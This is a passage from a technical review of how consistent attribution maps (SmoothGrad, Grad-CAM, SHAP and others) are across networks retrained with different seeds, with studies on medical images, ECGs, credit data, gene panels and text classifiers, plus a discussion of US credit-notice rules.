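| Most methods | 0.41–0.65 | – |
| Guided Grad-CAM, the least consistent method | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| First-degree atrioventricular block, all methods | 0.62 | – |
| Normal (sinus) rhythm, all methods | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Low QRS voltage, all methods | 0.54 | – |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy, all methods | 0.54 | – |

According to the abstract, the mean correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.65 for "most methods". The results section gives the same range without specifying what it covers, but it cannot cover all 12 methods, because SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM lie outside it. Across the nine diagnoses, the range was 0.54 to 0.62. Arends and colleagues also give an overall self-consistency of 0.52. This is lower than the value for any diagnosis, so it cannot be a plain average over the nine, and the main text does not explain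 how it was calculated.

The small differences between diagnoses fit the idea that redundant evidence makes maps diverge. First-degree atrioventricular block, a delay in the signal between the heart's upper and lower chambers, shows up mainly in one interval of the heartbeat. Left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, can raise the voltage in several leads, so different networks can rely on different ones. The researchers did not test this explanation.

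They consider the variation a problem partly because of implementation invariance, but that requirement does not cover networks that merely have similar test scores.

SmoothGrad's maps were consistent and also appeared to identify data that the networks used. Arends and colleagues replaced the highest-scored points in the ECGs with values interpolated from their neighbours plus some noise. With 30 per cent of the data replaced, AUC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing, when they replaced the points SmoothGrad scored highest, but was still 0.92 when they used Grad-CAM's scores. Some of the errors could have occurred because the altered ECGs are unusual inputs.

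Some of SmoothGrad's consistency may come from the ECG itself. When the researchers randomised all the weights of a network trained to detect atrial fibrillation, the correlation between its old and new maps did not fall to zero for SmoothGrad, input gradients or guided backpropagation. Two networks could therefore have similar maps partly because both maps follow the shape of the heartbeat.

### Regions instead of pixels

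Averaging a map over regions can reveal agreement that is hard to see in single pixels. Suppose each pixel's score is the sum of three parts. One is a regional pattern that all retrained networks share, with variance S. Another is a preference for certain regions that differs between networks, with variance N. The third is noise that differs from pixel to pixel, with variance P. If each region has m pixels, the expected correlation between two networks' regional averages is about

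$$r = \frac{S}{S + N + P/m}$$

With S = 1, N = 1 and P = 8, the correlation is 0.10 for single pixels and 0.48 for regions of 100 pixels. Averaging over larger regions cannot raise it above 0.5, because it does not remove a network's preference for certain regions.

Averaging over patients can remove some of that preference. For example, a network might favour the left side of the brain in one patient and the right side in the next. If nine tenths of N varies between patients in this way and the shared pattern is the same for everyone, the two networks' average maps over 1,000 patients have an expected correlation of 0.91. The same two networks could therefore have a correlation of 0.10, 0.48 or 0.91, depending on what the researcher compares.

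Regional scores for eye photographs showed little agreement. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, trained networks to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, from photographs of the back of the eye. They used 739 images and four architectures, and trained each architecture five times in cross-validation, leaving out a different fifth of the training images each time. Two networks with the same architecture therefore shared about three quarters of their training images, so differences between their maps may come from the data as well as from random choices in training.

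To compare the maps, Sigut and colleagues kept only the pixels that scored at least 75 per cent of each map's maximum. They then calculated the share of these pixels that fell in each of six sectors of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and in the background. This gave seven shares for each of the 148 test images, so each comparison is a Spearman correlation between two lists of 1,036 numbers.

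For VGG19 and InceptionV3, the median correlations between folds were mostly between 0 and 0.25. This was hardly above the baseline, since correlations between trained and untrained networks reached about 0.25 in absolute value. ResNet50 and Xception had higher medians, and some pairs exceeded 0.5. Correlations between networks with different architectures averaged about 0.125.

The low scores may come from redundant evidence in the images, as Sigut and colleagues suggest, and not from a failure of the attribution methods. They also made maps for the label each network predicted, correct or not, so some pairs of maps may explain opposite diagnoses. The cutoff may have lowered the agreement further because it discards most of the map. A small change in the highest scores can then move all the remaining pixels to another sector, so the cutoff does not average out pixel noise as the formula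 assumes.

### Brain scans

Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, separated the effects of random initialization and training data. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using maps of grey matter, which the disease shrinks. They then searched for the smallest set of places where adding grey matter would make the network classify patients as healthy. They optimised this set, called a mask, for a whole group of patients and summed its values in each of 120 brain regions.

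Masks from networks trained on the same data with different initializations had a cosine similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.65 when the training data also differed. Most of the disagreement was therefore present without any change in the data. Both scores are lower than the 0.80 between masks for different patients, but the comparison is not exact because the 0.80 comes from masks for single scans.

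A better comparison applies the method to the same network with two groups of patients, one from the original study and the other from a separate Australian study. The similarity was between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.69 between retrained networks. The method was therefore fairly repeatable for a fixed network, and retraining changed the masks much more than changing the patients did. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, a 2022 review, likewise attributes the differences to a lack of robustness in the network, because its performance did not change.

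The masks did agree on some regions. In all five cross-validation folds, the five most affected regions included at least one hippocampus and parahippocampal gyrus, memory areas that Alzheimer's disease damages. Others, such as the putamen and thalamus, appeared in only one fold's list. A researcher who trained one network would probably identify the hippocampal area correctly but might also report regions that would not appear in another run's list.

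Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, also found low agreement between maps for Alzheimer's disease. They trained a network with ten seeds and, for each of six attribution methods, compared the maps using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the networks give the same scores. No method exceeded 0.5. However, the networks' accuracy was only 0.75, about what labelling everyone healthy would achieve, since 512 of the 678 people in the dataset were healthy. Networks that have learned so little may have unstable maps for that reason alone.

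The clearest evidence of stability comes from a larger study by Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*. They trained networks on brain scans from 10,000 people to predict which of ten age and sex groups a person belonged to. They repeated this 20 times, each time drawing new training, validation and test sets from 12,314 people. The networks were right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

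For each run, Abrol and colleagues calculated each brain region's average relevance in two ways, from gradients and from how much the predicted probability fell when the region was covered. Most regions' relevance stayed within a narrow range across the 20 runs, apart from a few outliers, even though the training data changed. However, any two training sets shared about 8,100 people on average. The reported correlation of 0.92 is between the two methods' average results, not between runs.

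These are averages over people, so individual maps may have varied more. Their stability may also partly reflect anatomy that all the scans share. Comparing these averages with the regional averages of untrained networks would show how much of the stability comes from learning.

### Stable rankings across seeds

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses regional rankings to detect shortcuts, misleading cues that happen to predict the label in the training data. Its method, OSCAR, ranks the regions of each image by their average score, then takes each region's median rank over all test images to produce one ranking per network. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to recognise blond hair on photographs in which hair colour was strongly associated with gender. They compared its ranking with that of a network trained to recognise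 gender, after removing what a network trained on balanced data could explain. A high correlation suggests that the two classifiers use the same parts of the face.

This correlation was 0.96 for ResNet50. Achara and colleagues retrained all three networks with different seeds and found that it remained highly stable for ResNet50 and InceptionV3. They report similar stability for a vision transformer over 100 seeds. For other architectures, stability depended on the attribution method. VGG16 was more stable with layer-wise relevance propagation, and MobileNetV3 with Grad-CAM.

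The main seed test used photographs of faces, not medical images, and measured the correlation between networks trained for different tasks, not the similarity between two maps from the same kind of network. It is still indirect evidence that the rankings are stable, because the correlation would probably change if each network's ranking changed greatly with the seed.

Achara and colleagues attribute the stability partly to averaging over blocks, which smooths out pixel noise. That is unlikely to explain the Grad-CAM results, because ResNet50's final layer has only 7 by 7 cells for these images and the blocks in the seed test were smaller than those cells. Taking the median over 1,000 test images probably contributed more.

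An average score can also hide disagreement about individual images. In *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026) trained a network three times to detect foreign objects in chest X-rays and checked whether each map's highest point lay on or near an object. Grad-CAM maps succeeded in 54.5 per cent of images on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.8 points between runs. At this success rate, the maps from two networks could both succeed on as few as 9 per cent of the images. NormGrad, which combines the sizes of a layer's activations and gradients, succeeded in about 85 per cent, so its maps from two networks must both succeed on at least about 70 per cent, though they may highlight different objects.

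### Why SmoothGrad ranks last on X-rays and first on ECGs

SmoothGrad was the least repeatable method for both lung diseases but the most self-consistent for ECGs. Guided Grad-CAM passed the 0.5 test on X-rays but ranked last on ECGs. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| Possible reason | X-ray study | ECG study | Tested on retrained networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
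| Measure | SSIM | Pearson correlation | Only on photographs, with other measures |
| Data | Two-dimensional images | Aligned heartbeats | No |
| Training | Fine-tuning on 8,646 or 12,039 X-rays | Random starting weights, 871,273 ECGs | No |
| Smoothing of finished maps | Raw maps with signs kept | Filter over about 60 milliseconds | No |
| Grad-CAM resolution | 10 by 10 cells | Few positions in time at the last layer | No |
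| Number of networks | Two per disease | Ten per diagnosis | No |

The choice of similarity measure alone could reverse the order of SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM. Suppose two maps share a broad pattern with variance 4, and each has its own fine texture with variance 1. Their Pearson correlation is 4/(4+1) = 0.8. SSIM compares the maps within small windows, where the broad pattern is almost constant and only the unrelated textures vary, so it is close to 0. SmoothGrad maps may have this structure. Guided Grad-CAM maps are often blank over large areas, which raises SSIM but barely changes Pearson correlation. Calculating both measures for both sets of maps would test this explanation.

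The type of data could also matter. Every heartbeat has the same sequence of waves at roughly the same times, so maps of different people's ECGs may correlate strongly. Part of SmoothGrad's 0.82 would then reflect this alignment. The correlation between maps of different patients would show how large that part is.

When Ozer and colleagues slightly blurred their finished X-ray maps, the success rate of the gradient multiplied by the input rose from 16 to 67 per cent, while Grad-CAM's fell from 57 to 55 per cent. This shows that smoothing can move a map's highest point, but it does not show that smoothing makes retrained networks agree. Arends and colleagues describe their filter as part of their comparison of attribution methods, but do not make clear whether they also used it when comparing seeds.

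Low resolution might explain why Grad-CAM's results differ across studies. It had the highest signal-to-noise ratios in the experiments with 30 image classifiers, but it varied more than any other method on ECGs, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Arun and colleagues note that a change in one of the 100 cells affects a large area of the enlarged map. The ECG network halves the time resolution every two layers, so a Grad-CAM map from its last layer would have very few positions. A change in one of them could turn a high correlation into a low or negative one.

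Chance may also have affected the X-ray ranking. For pneumothorax, SmoothGrad's maps were more alike between InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 than between two copies of InceptionV3 trained with different seeds. Changing the architecture should alter maps at least as much as changing the seed, so the maps from those two copies may have been unusually different.

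## Credit and medical records: the same label with different leading features

Researchers can compare two networks' maps of a credit file field by field, without the resolution and smoothing problems that complicate heatmaps. Lenders cite these fields as reasons when they turn someone down. If retraining changes which fields score highest, it can change the reasons an applicant receives for the same refusal.

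In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) retrained thousands of networks, most of them on data of this kind. They also proved that two classifiers can agree on every label and still have completely different gradients.

### Identical labels with unrelated gradients

The theorem concerns binary classifiers, which compute a score h(x) and choose one of two labels according to its sign. For any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function g, even one unrelated to h, there is another classifier that gives every input the same label as the first but whose score has the gradient of g everywhere outside an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary.

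The proof builds this second classifier, and one dimension is enough to see how. Let the first classifier have the score h(x) = x, so that it labels every x above zero positive. Let g be the wave sin x, which stays between −1 and 1. Where x is positive, add 1.1 to the wave, so that it runs between 0.1 and 2.1 and never drops below zero. Where x is negative, subtract 1.1, so that it never rises above zero:

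$$\hat h(x)=\begin{cases}\sin x+1.1 & \text{if } x>0.01\\ \sin x-1.1 & \text{if } x<-0.01\end{cases}$$

The two pieces do not meet at zero, but a network's score has to be continuous. The construction therefore multiplies each piece by |x|/0.01 within 0.01 of zero, which shrinks both to zero at the boundary without changing their signs.

The new classifier assigns the same labels as the old one. But adding a constant to a function leaves its slope unchanged, so outside the strip the new score's slope is cos x, the slope of the wave. At x = 3 the slope is 1 for the first classifier and −0.99 for the second. Someone comparing the input gradients would conclude that raising x strengthens the positive label in the first classifier and weakens it in the second.

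When there are two features, the maps can highlight different ones. Suppose the label depends only on the sign of x₁ and the second classifier's score uses sin x₂. The first classifier's gradient is (1, 0). Outside the strip, the second's is (0, cos x₂), so its map highlights only x₂, which never affects the label. Integrated Gradients can do better on the second classifier if its path crosses the boundary. From the reference (−1, 0) to the input (1, π/2), it gives x₁ a score of about 2.2 and x₂ about 1.0. With a reference on the same side of the boundary as the input, x₁ would again score zero.

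The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. It also applies to labels, not scores, so it does not conflict with implementation invariance.

Training does depend on scores, because the usual loss is higher for a correct but uncertain prediction. If the scores are logits, the wave classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 0.52 at its lowest points, and further training would raise it. Raising the probability does not by itself remove the wave. Replacing 1.1 with 6 puts every score on the positive side between 5 and 7 and all the probabilities above 0.99, but leaves the gradients unchanged.

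Credit data restrict the scores more, because people with similar records sometimes repay and sometimes default. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual default rate among such people, so two well-trained networks should have similar scores where data are plentiful. But similar scores can still have different slopes. For example, adding 0.001 sin(1000x) to a score changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 1.

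Ordinary training can produce a milder version of this. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, trained 200 small networks on artificial data with two features, changing only the seed. They kept the best 3 per cent, which had validation accuracies between 93.3 and 93.6 per cent. For some inputs, these networks had nearly the same output but gradients in very different directions.

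### Retraining on credit, census and medical data

Black and colleagues used five tabular datasets and two image datasets. German Credit and Taiwanese Credit contain people's financial records and whether they were creditworthy. Adult contains US census records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Warfarin covers 4,819 patients who need a low, medium or high dose of a blood thinner, and Seizure contains recordings of brain activity. The image datasets are FashionMNIST and 5,000 images of colorectal cancer tissue.

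The researchers tested two small changes to training: using a new seed, which changed the starting weights, and removing a single training example. For each change, they trained 500 networks per tabular dataset and 200 per image dataset. They then drew 24 networks per tabular dataset, computed input gradients for the test set, and compared all 276 pairs of networks. As a baseline, they measured how similar one network's maps were for different inputs.

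| Dataset | Top-5 overlap: baseline | New seed | One example removed | Rank correlation: baseline | New seed | One example removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Adult | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

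The baselines in the table come from the seed experiment. Those for the removal experiment were within 0.06 of them.

Black and colleagues found an overlap of 0.27 for German Credit, which means that two networks' maps of the same applicant shared 1.35 of their top five features on average. Two random selections of five from the network's 61 inputs would share about 0.4, so this is more than chance would produce. But it is only slightly more than the 1.0 shared by a single network's maps of two different applicants.

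Some of the disagreement between maps on German Credit may arise because the networks gave applicants different labels. The averages include every test applicant, and for 57 per cent of them at least one of the 276 pairs of networks disagreed about the label. Two networks that disagree about whether someone is creditworthy would naturally have different maps. In the other datasets, the share was between 4 and 10 per cent, so differing labels probably affected the averages much less.

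Data preparation may also have lowered agreement. German Credit has 20 attributes, but a categorical attribute such as the type of savings account has one input per category, and exactly one of these is switched on for each applicant. Adding the same amount to the weights of all these inputs and subtracting it from the bias changes the gradient but not the output for any real applicant. The loss therefore does not determine this part of the gradient, much as it did not determine how two matching pixels shared their weight. Two networks also count as disagreeing if they score different categories of the same attribute highest. Adding up the scores for each attribute before comparing the maps would fix this problem, but part of the gradient would still be undetermined.

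Seeds mattered much less for Warfarin, Taiwanese Credit and Adult. The overlap baseline is high for these datasets because some fields score highly for almost everyone, but two networks' leading fields for the same person still overlapped far more than the baseline. On Adult, the networks shared about four of their top five fields. The claim that retraining changes the leading features is therefore too strong for tabular data, even within this study.

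One possible reason is the amount of data relative to the size of the network. The German Credit network has roughly 17,000 weights and 700 training examples, while the Adult network has about 20,000 weights and 14,891 examples, and the Taiwanese Credit network has about 1,600 weights and 22,500 examples. But the German Credit and Seizure networks are also the only ones with three hidden layers, and greater depth made maps less stable in the image experiments too. Seizure's inputs are 178 readings from a continuous signal, and neighbouring readings probably contain much of the same information. Training networks of several depths on growing subsets of one dataset would separate these explanations.

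Removing one example changed the maps less than a new seed did in every tabular dataset. Still, with one of about 700 applicants missing, two German Credit networks shared only about half of their top five features. Including or leaving out one person's record could therefore change the reasons someone else receives for a credit decision. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since the researchers trained with TensorFlow on a graphics card. Retraining with the same data and seed would show how much.

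The image results are mixed. For colorectal tissue, two networks' maps of the same image had an SSIM of 0.82, compared with 0.18 for different images in the same network. Only this network started from pretrained weights, so the result fits the expectation that fine-tuned networks differ less. Removing one example gave a similar SSIM of 0.81. On FashionMNIST, two networks' maps of the same image had an SSIM of only 0.25, half the baseline of 0.50, but their top five pixels overlapped by 0.26, against a baseline of zero.

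As with image maps, averaging networks raised agreement, roughly doubling it on the main measures. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also found that ensembles of equally good models give more consistent explanations. Black and colleagues added a rule for withholding the label when the networks' vote is close. With a 5 per cent significance threshold, an ensemble of five networks never gives a label, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.25 per cent of the time if both labels were equally likely. With ten networks, at least nine must agree. On German Credit, ensembles of ten withheld the label for 29 per cent of applicants and ensembles of 20 for about 17 per cent, leaving a lender to decide those cases another way.

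### One refused applicant

Brunet and colleagues ask readers to imagine being refused a loan and told that their existing lines of credit counted heavily against them. They then learn that, with a trivially different model, the lender would have said those lines of credit helped. The invented scores below show how this can happen. A lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk of default above 0.50, and the average applicant has a risk of 0.30. After refusing one applicant, the lender retrains its network on the same data with a new seed, and the applicant reapplies with an unchanged record.

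| Field | SHAP score, first network | SHAP score, second network |
|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| Card balance | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Number of credit lines | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Loan amount | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| Time in current job | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Savings | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| **Predicted risk** | **0.68** | **0.68** |

In both columns, the scores add up to 0.38, the difference between the applicant's risk and the average. Both networks refuse the loan with the same confidence, but they share none of their three highest-scored fields. The number of credit lines raises the risk in the first network and lowers it in the second. An applicant who closes some accounts after the first refusal might therefore get no benefit, or even a higher predicted risk, when the second network assesses the new application.

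Brunet and colleagues measured how often explanations change in this way. On each of three datasets, two on credit and one on car insurance, they tried 408 combinations of model type and settings, covering logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. They then trained 100 copies of the best combination, changing only the seed, and computed Shapley scores for 1,000 people. They used the same random samples in the Shapley calculation for every copy, so two copies that computed the same function would have had identical scores.

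They counted two explanations as different unless the top fields and the direction of each field's effect matched exactly. They counted two explanations as contradictory if at least one top field in either explanation had the opposite effect in the other. The table gives the results with a sample of 100 people as the reference.

| Dataset | Different top three | Different top five | Contradiction in top three | Contradiction in top five |
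|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 51.1% | 67.2% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Serious delinquency | 35.6% | 47.1% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Car insurance claims | 43.4% | 60.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

When the reference was a single average applicant instead, the top three fields differed in 48 to 72 per cent of comparisons. A reversal in a top-three field, like the refused applicant's, would occur in 0.2 to 7.9 per cent of comparisons, depending on the dataset and reference.

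The large percentages come from a strict test. It counts two explanations as different even if they share two of their top three fields, and a tiny change in scores can swap the third and fourth fields. Black and colleagues measured overlap, which counts partial matches, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

Most of these differences arose when the two models made the same decision. If the lender accepted half of all applicants, two equally good models disagreed about an applicant in 4.35 to 12.7 per cent of comparisons. Even if the explanations differed in all of those cases, the models would still have made the same decision with different leading fields in at least 23 per cent of comparisons on the most stable credit dataset.

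A lender cannot reliably spot these applicants by checking whether several networks give them similar risk scores. In the credit card and insurance data, variation in predictions was almost uncorrelated with agreement between explanations. In the delinquency data, explanations agreed somewhat less for people whose predictions varied more.

Correlated fields make contradictions more likely, as Brunet and colleagues show for a linear model with a penalty α on squared weights. Consider every weight vector whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If a field is independent of the others and has mean zero and variance σ², its weight can lie anywhere within

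$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2+\alpha}}$$

of its best value. With σ² = 1 and both ε and α equal to 0.01, a weight whose best value is 0.2 can range from 0.10 to 0.30. If the field has a correlation of 0.95 with another field of the same variance, the range widens to between −0.09 and 0.49, so the field can count in either direction. Credit files often contain such pairs, for example a person's card bills in successive months. Retraining alone would not move a linear model through this range, but it might move a neural network.

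Changing the type of model as well as the seed has a larger effect. Brunet and colleagues also compared the best 3 per cent of all the models they tried, which could differ in type and settings. On the credit card data, 36.5 to 46.6 per cent of these comparisons had a contradiction in the top three features. Thackshanaramana gives the example of a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk. A model made of decision trees attributes 38 per cent of the assessment to prior convictions, while a logistic regression attributes 42 per cent to age.

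### What US credit rules require of the reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, gives lenders 30 days after receiving a complete application to report their decision. A lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

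The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may simply list "length of residence".

Both of the refused applicant's notices could meet this standard, because each describes the network that made that decision. The commentary does not require the reasons to stay the same when a lender replaces its model. If each notice listed the four fields that raised the risk most, both would include the missed payment and the loan amount, though in a different order. Notices may therefore agree more often than the results of Brunet and colleagues suggest, because the top fields in those results also include ones that lowered the applicant's risk.

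The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 10 points for savings and 20 for debts. Applicants who barely passed average 15 and 33, so the first comparison makes debts the main reason, with a shortfall of 13 points against 5 for savings. All applicants average 30 and 35, so the second makes savings the main reason, with a shortfall of 20 against 15 for debts. For a linear scorecard, the second comparison gives the same result as SHAP, apart from the sign. The reasons can therefore change without retraining if the lender switches methods.

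Sampling noise in SHAP can make two runs rank the fields differently even on the same network, as Hwang and colleagues found. When that happens, at least one of the rankings does not match the exact scores. The commentary does not discuss this problem, and its methods are better suited to scorecards that assign points to each factor than to neural networks. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed notices for decisions that rely on complex algorithms, but the agency withdrew it in May 2025, along with a later circular on its sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

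Regulation B still includes the duty to give specific reasons after a rule that took effect in July 2026. The rule's three main changes concern discrimination by effect, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose that they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The refused applicant's two networks use the same fields, so the full list of data would be the same for both. It would help the applicant find a mistake in the record, but not work out which fields led to the refusal.

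### Gene panels from equally accurate linear models

Explanations can also diverge in models that are not neural networks. Medical researchers often build a gene panel, a short list of genes reported as important, from a classifier's highest-scored features. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 strengths of the penalty on squared weights and 100 ways of splitting the patients into training and test sets.

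The training problem is convex, so the seed is not the cause here. The penalty strength changes the solution. With the settings that Bensmail uses, a small value of C means a strong penalty, and the best weights satisfy

$$\mathbf w = C\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,\mathbf x_i$$

where x_i is the gene activity of sample i, y_i is 1 for a tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and p_i is the predicted probability of a tumour. With a strong penalty, the predictions hardly differ between samples, so every sample contributes and the weights largely follow the average difference between tumours and normal tissue. With a weak penalty, the model classifies easy samples with near certainty, so y_i − p_i is close to zero for them and the hard samples determine the weights. This may explain why the two ends of the range favour different genes.

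Strongly and weakly penalised models both had a mean accuracy of about 98 per cent, differing by only 0.21 percentage points. But the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly penalised models and in none for the weakly penalised ones. For the gene CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. A researcher choosing the penalty by accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either list.

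Averaging did not solve the problem. Bensmail simulated researchers who fit models over a range of penalties, average the explanations and report the top 50 genes. The reported panel shared 41 genes with the most similar single model, but which model was most similar depended on where the researcher had centred the range. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports from a conventional range. For 43 of the 50 simulated researchers, the panel mixed genes from the two ends more fully than any model they had fitted.

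Results were less stable when Bensmail refitted a reconstruction of a published workflow on 20 resamples of its patients. Averaging the explanations across refits gave a panel of 50 genes. The closest single refit contained 23 of them, and no gene appeared in all 20 refits. Each refit used a different sample of patients, so the result reflects sensitivity to the data as well as to the fitting procedure.

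Bensmail also varied only the seed for two other kinds of model on the tumour data. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, mostly gave the same explanation across seeds. The deep networks' scores mostly agreed in direction too, but a minority pointed the opposite way.

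## Text classifiers fine-tuned with different seeds

A film review usually praises or condemns the film several times, so a network can often label it correctly from any one of several words. If such redundant evidence makes saliency maps diverge, the maps of text classifiers fine-tuned with different seeds should diverge. But most text classifiers start from a pretrained language network, called an encoder, and two classifiers with the same encoder may have similar maps even before fine-tuning. A comparison therefore has to separate the encoder's effect on the maps from the effect of fine-tuning.

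### Early evidence from 2019

Madhyastha and Jain (2019) knew of no earlier work on how the seed affects explanations. They trained each classifier ten times, changing only the seed. The classifiers were convolutional networks and LSTMs (which read a text one word at a time) with an attention layer on top, all small by current standards. The texts included film reviews, news stories, tweets and hospital notes. On average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important words differed between seeds. The results were similar for attention weights, input gradients and LIME, and a repeat with 100 seeds confirmed the attention results.

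The networks may have shared more of their top words than these percentages suggest. Madhyastha and Jain compared the top 20 per cent of words using the Jaccard distance. If the percentages are Jaccard distances, 50 per cent means that two networks share two thirds of their top words, while two random selections would have a distance of about 89 per cent. Some of the remaining difference may come from LIME's sampling noise and from texts that the networks labelled differently, since Madhyastha and Jain do not say that they excluded either.

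They also compared complete attention distributions, using the relative entropy

$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where p and q are the weights that two networks give to word i. It is zero if the weights are identical. For three words with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in one network and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) in the other, it is 0.63. The diabetes task, whose hospital notes average 1,858 words, had some of the highest values.

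As a remedy, Madhyastha and Jain averaged the weights that a network passed through during training and replaced its current weights with this average after every pass through the data. This cut the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds by 72 per cent on average, and in one example it cut the relative entropy by about 60 per cent. The networks' top words also overlapped more after averaging, which flatter attention would not explain. Flatter attention could explain the lower relative entropy, since the attention weights (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) and (0.31, 0.33, 0.36) put the words in opposite orders but have a relative entropy of only 0.01.

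### New final layers on the same encoder

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on pretrained encoders in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller distilled version of each. The models classified the sentiment of financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews and complete film reviews, and predicted people's professions from short biographies.

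For each of the 16 combinations, the researchers added two new layers to the encoder and trained two networks that differed only in the starting weights of these layers. They either kept the encoder fixed or let only its last two layers change, so most of the encoder was identical in both networks. The two networks predicted the same label for 88 to 98 per cent of the test texts, and the comparison includes only those texts.

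Both networks gave a positive label to a sentence describing a film as a deftly wrought suspense yarn. The top quarter of the first network's gradient map contained "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". The second network's contained "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and both pieces of "deftly", which the encoder splits in two. The two sets share two of their ten distinct words and word pieces, a Jaccard overlap of 0.20. For another sentence, about an infectious cultural fable, the two networks had the same top five words.

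The average overlap was much higher than in the first example. The table gives the mean over all 16 combinations, next to the overlap between a trained and an "untrained" network.

| Attribution method | Two trained networks | Trained and "untrained" network | Combinations in which the two overlaps differ by at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 12 of 16 |
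| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 7 of 16 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0 of 16 |

An overlap of 0.68 means that the two networks share about four out of five top words. Two random selections of a quarter of the words would have an overlap of about 0.14. (One sentence in the paper gives both gradient averages as comparisons with the untrained network, but the individual results show that 0.68 belongs to the two trained networks.)

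Zafar and colleagues argue that networks that predict the same labels should have the same maps, and conclude that the attribution methods fail the test. They appeal to implementation invariance, but that principle does not cover networks that merely agree on labels. The cause they suggest, redundant evidence in the text, would produce different maps even if the methods were sound.

### What the untrained network shares with the trained one

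Zafar and colleagues made their "untrained" network by keeping the first trained network's encoder and giving new random weights only to the layers on top. In the gradient results, this network agreed with a trained network as much as another trained network did. Because its encoder was already trained, this agreement doesn't show that fine-tuning left no trace in the maps.

This matters because a gradient passes through the encoder on its way back to the words. By the chain rule, the score of word i is

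$$\text{score}_i = \lVert J_i^{\top} v \rVert$$

where the matrix J_i describes how the encoder's output responds to small changes in the word, and the vector v describes how the class score responds to the encoder's output. The trained and "untrained" networks have the same J_i for every word and differ only in v. If the encoder's output is very sensitive to one word, that word gets a high score for almost any v. The second trained network, by contrast, may have a slightly different encoder, because fine-tuning could change its last two layers. The "untrained" network could therefore resemble the first trained network more closely than a retrained one does.

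For one financial headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, the trained and "untrained" networks had the same eight top tokens. These included "down", which is evidence of bad news, but also a comma, a full stop and "friday". The gradient map of a trained network may highlight such tokens regardless of the task. High overlap between two gradient maps is therefore weak evidence that both networks learned to use the same words.

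SHAP's result is stronger. Kernel SHAP works from the network's outputs, which change completely when the final layers are random, and its overlap fell from 0.65 to 0.29. In 15 of the 16 combinations, two trained networks agreed with each other more than a trained network agreed with an "untrained" one. The exception was RoBERTa on complete film reviews, where the "untrained" network's label rarely changed, no matter how many words the researchers removed.

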